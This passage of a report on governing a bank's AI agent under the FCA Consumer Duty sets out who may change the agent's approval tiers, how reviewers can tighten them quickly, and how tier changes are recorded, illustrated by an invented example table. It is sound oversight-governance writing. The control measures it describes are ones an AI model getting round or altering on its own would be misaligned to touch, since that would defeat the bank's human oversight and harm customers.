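No conduct rule specifies who may change a tier. Senior managers remain responsible for what the agent does, so one of them should be in charge of the tiers. As with the estimates of harm, that person should not be the manager who runs the agent.

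Tightening a tier should be easier than loosening it. A reviewer or complaint handler who sees a serious problem should be able to tighten the tier immediately for, say, 72 hours. Loosening it should require the owner's decision, audit results and the compliance team's agreement. Neither the agent nor its supplier should be able to change the settings.

Tightening approval rules can also cause harm, so the bank should agree in advance on an emergency setting for each type of action. For card blocks, this setting might be a faster check after the block.

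The FCA's guidance lets firms decide which records they need to keep for the Duty, within its general record-keeping rules. The July 2026 review gives the best idea of what a supervisor would expect. The FCA criticised incomplete trails from the problem to the action and its outcome, and gave as good practice records with named owners, target dates and progress updates. Besides its log of individual actions, a bank could keep a record like this invented one for each change of tier:

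| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Switches to app-only statements move from "act freely" to "delay" |
| Evidence | 14 complaints in May 2027, 11 of them from customers with poor eyesight |
| Cause | The agent could not see support needs stored in the mortgage system |
| Decision | Name and role of the tier owner, date, and compliance team's agreement |
| Alternative rejected | Approval for every format change, because most customers asked for the switch and can read the app |
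| Expected result | No more than two such complaints a month by August |
| Actual result | Six in August. The bank connected the mortgage system in September and had one in October |

Under the Duty, the board should review and challenge this kind of information. The FCA found that many boards concentrated on approving reports. A director reading this record in August should have asked why six more customers had complained after the bank changed the tier.
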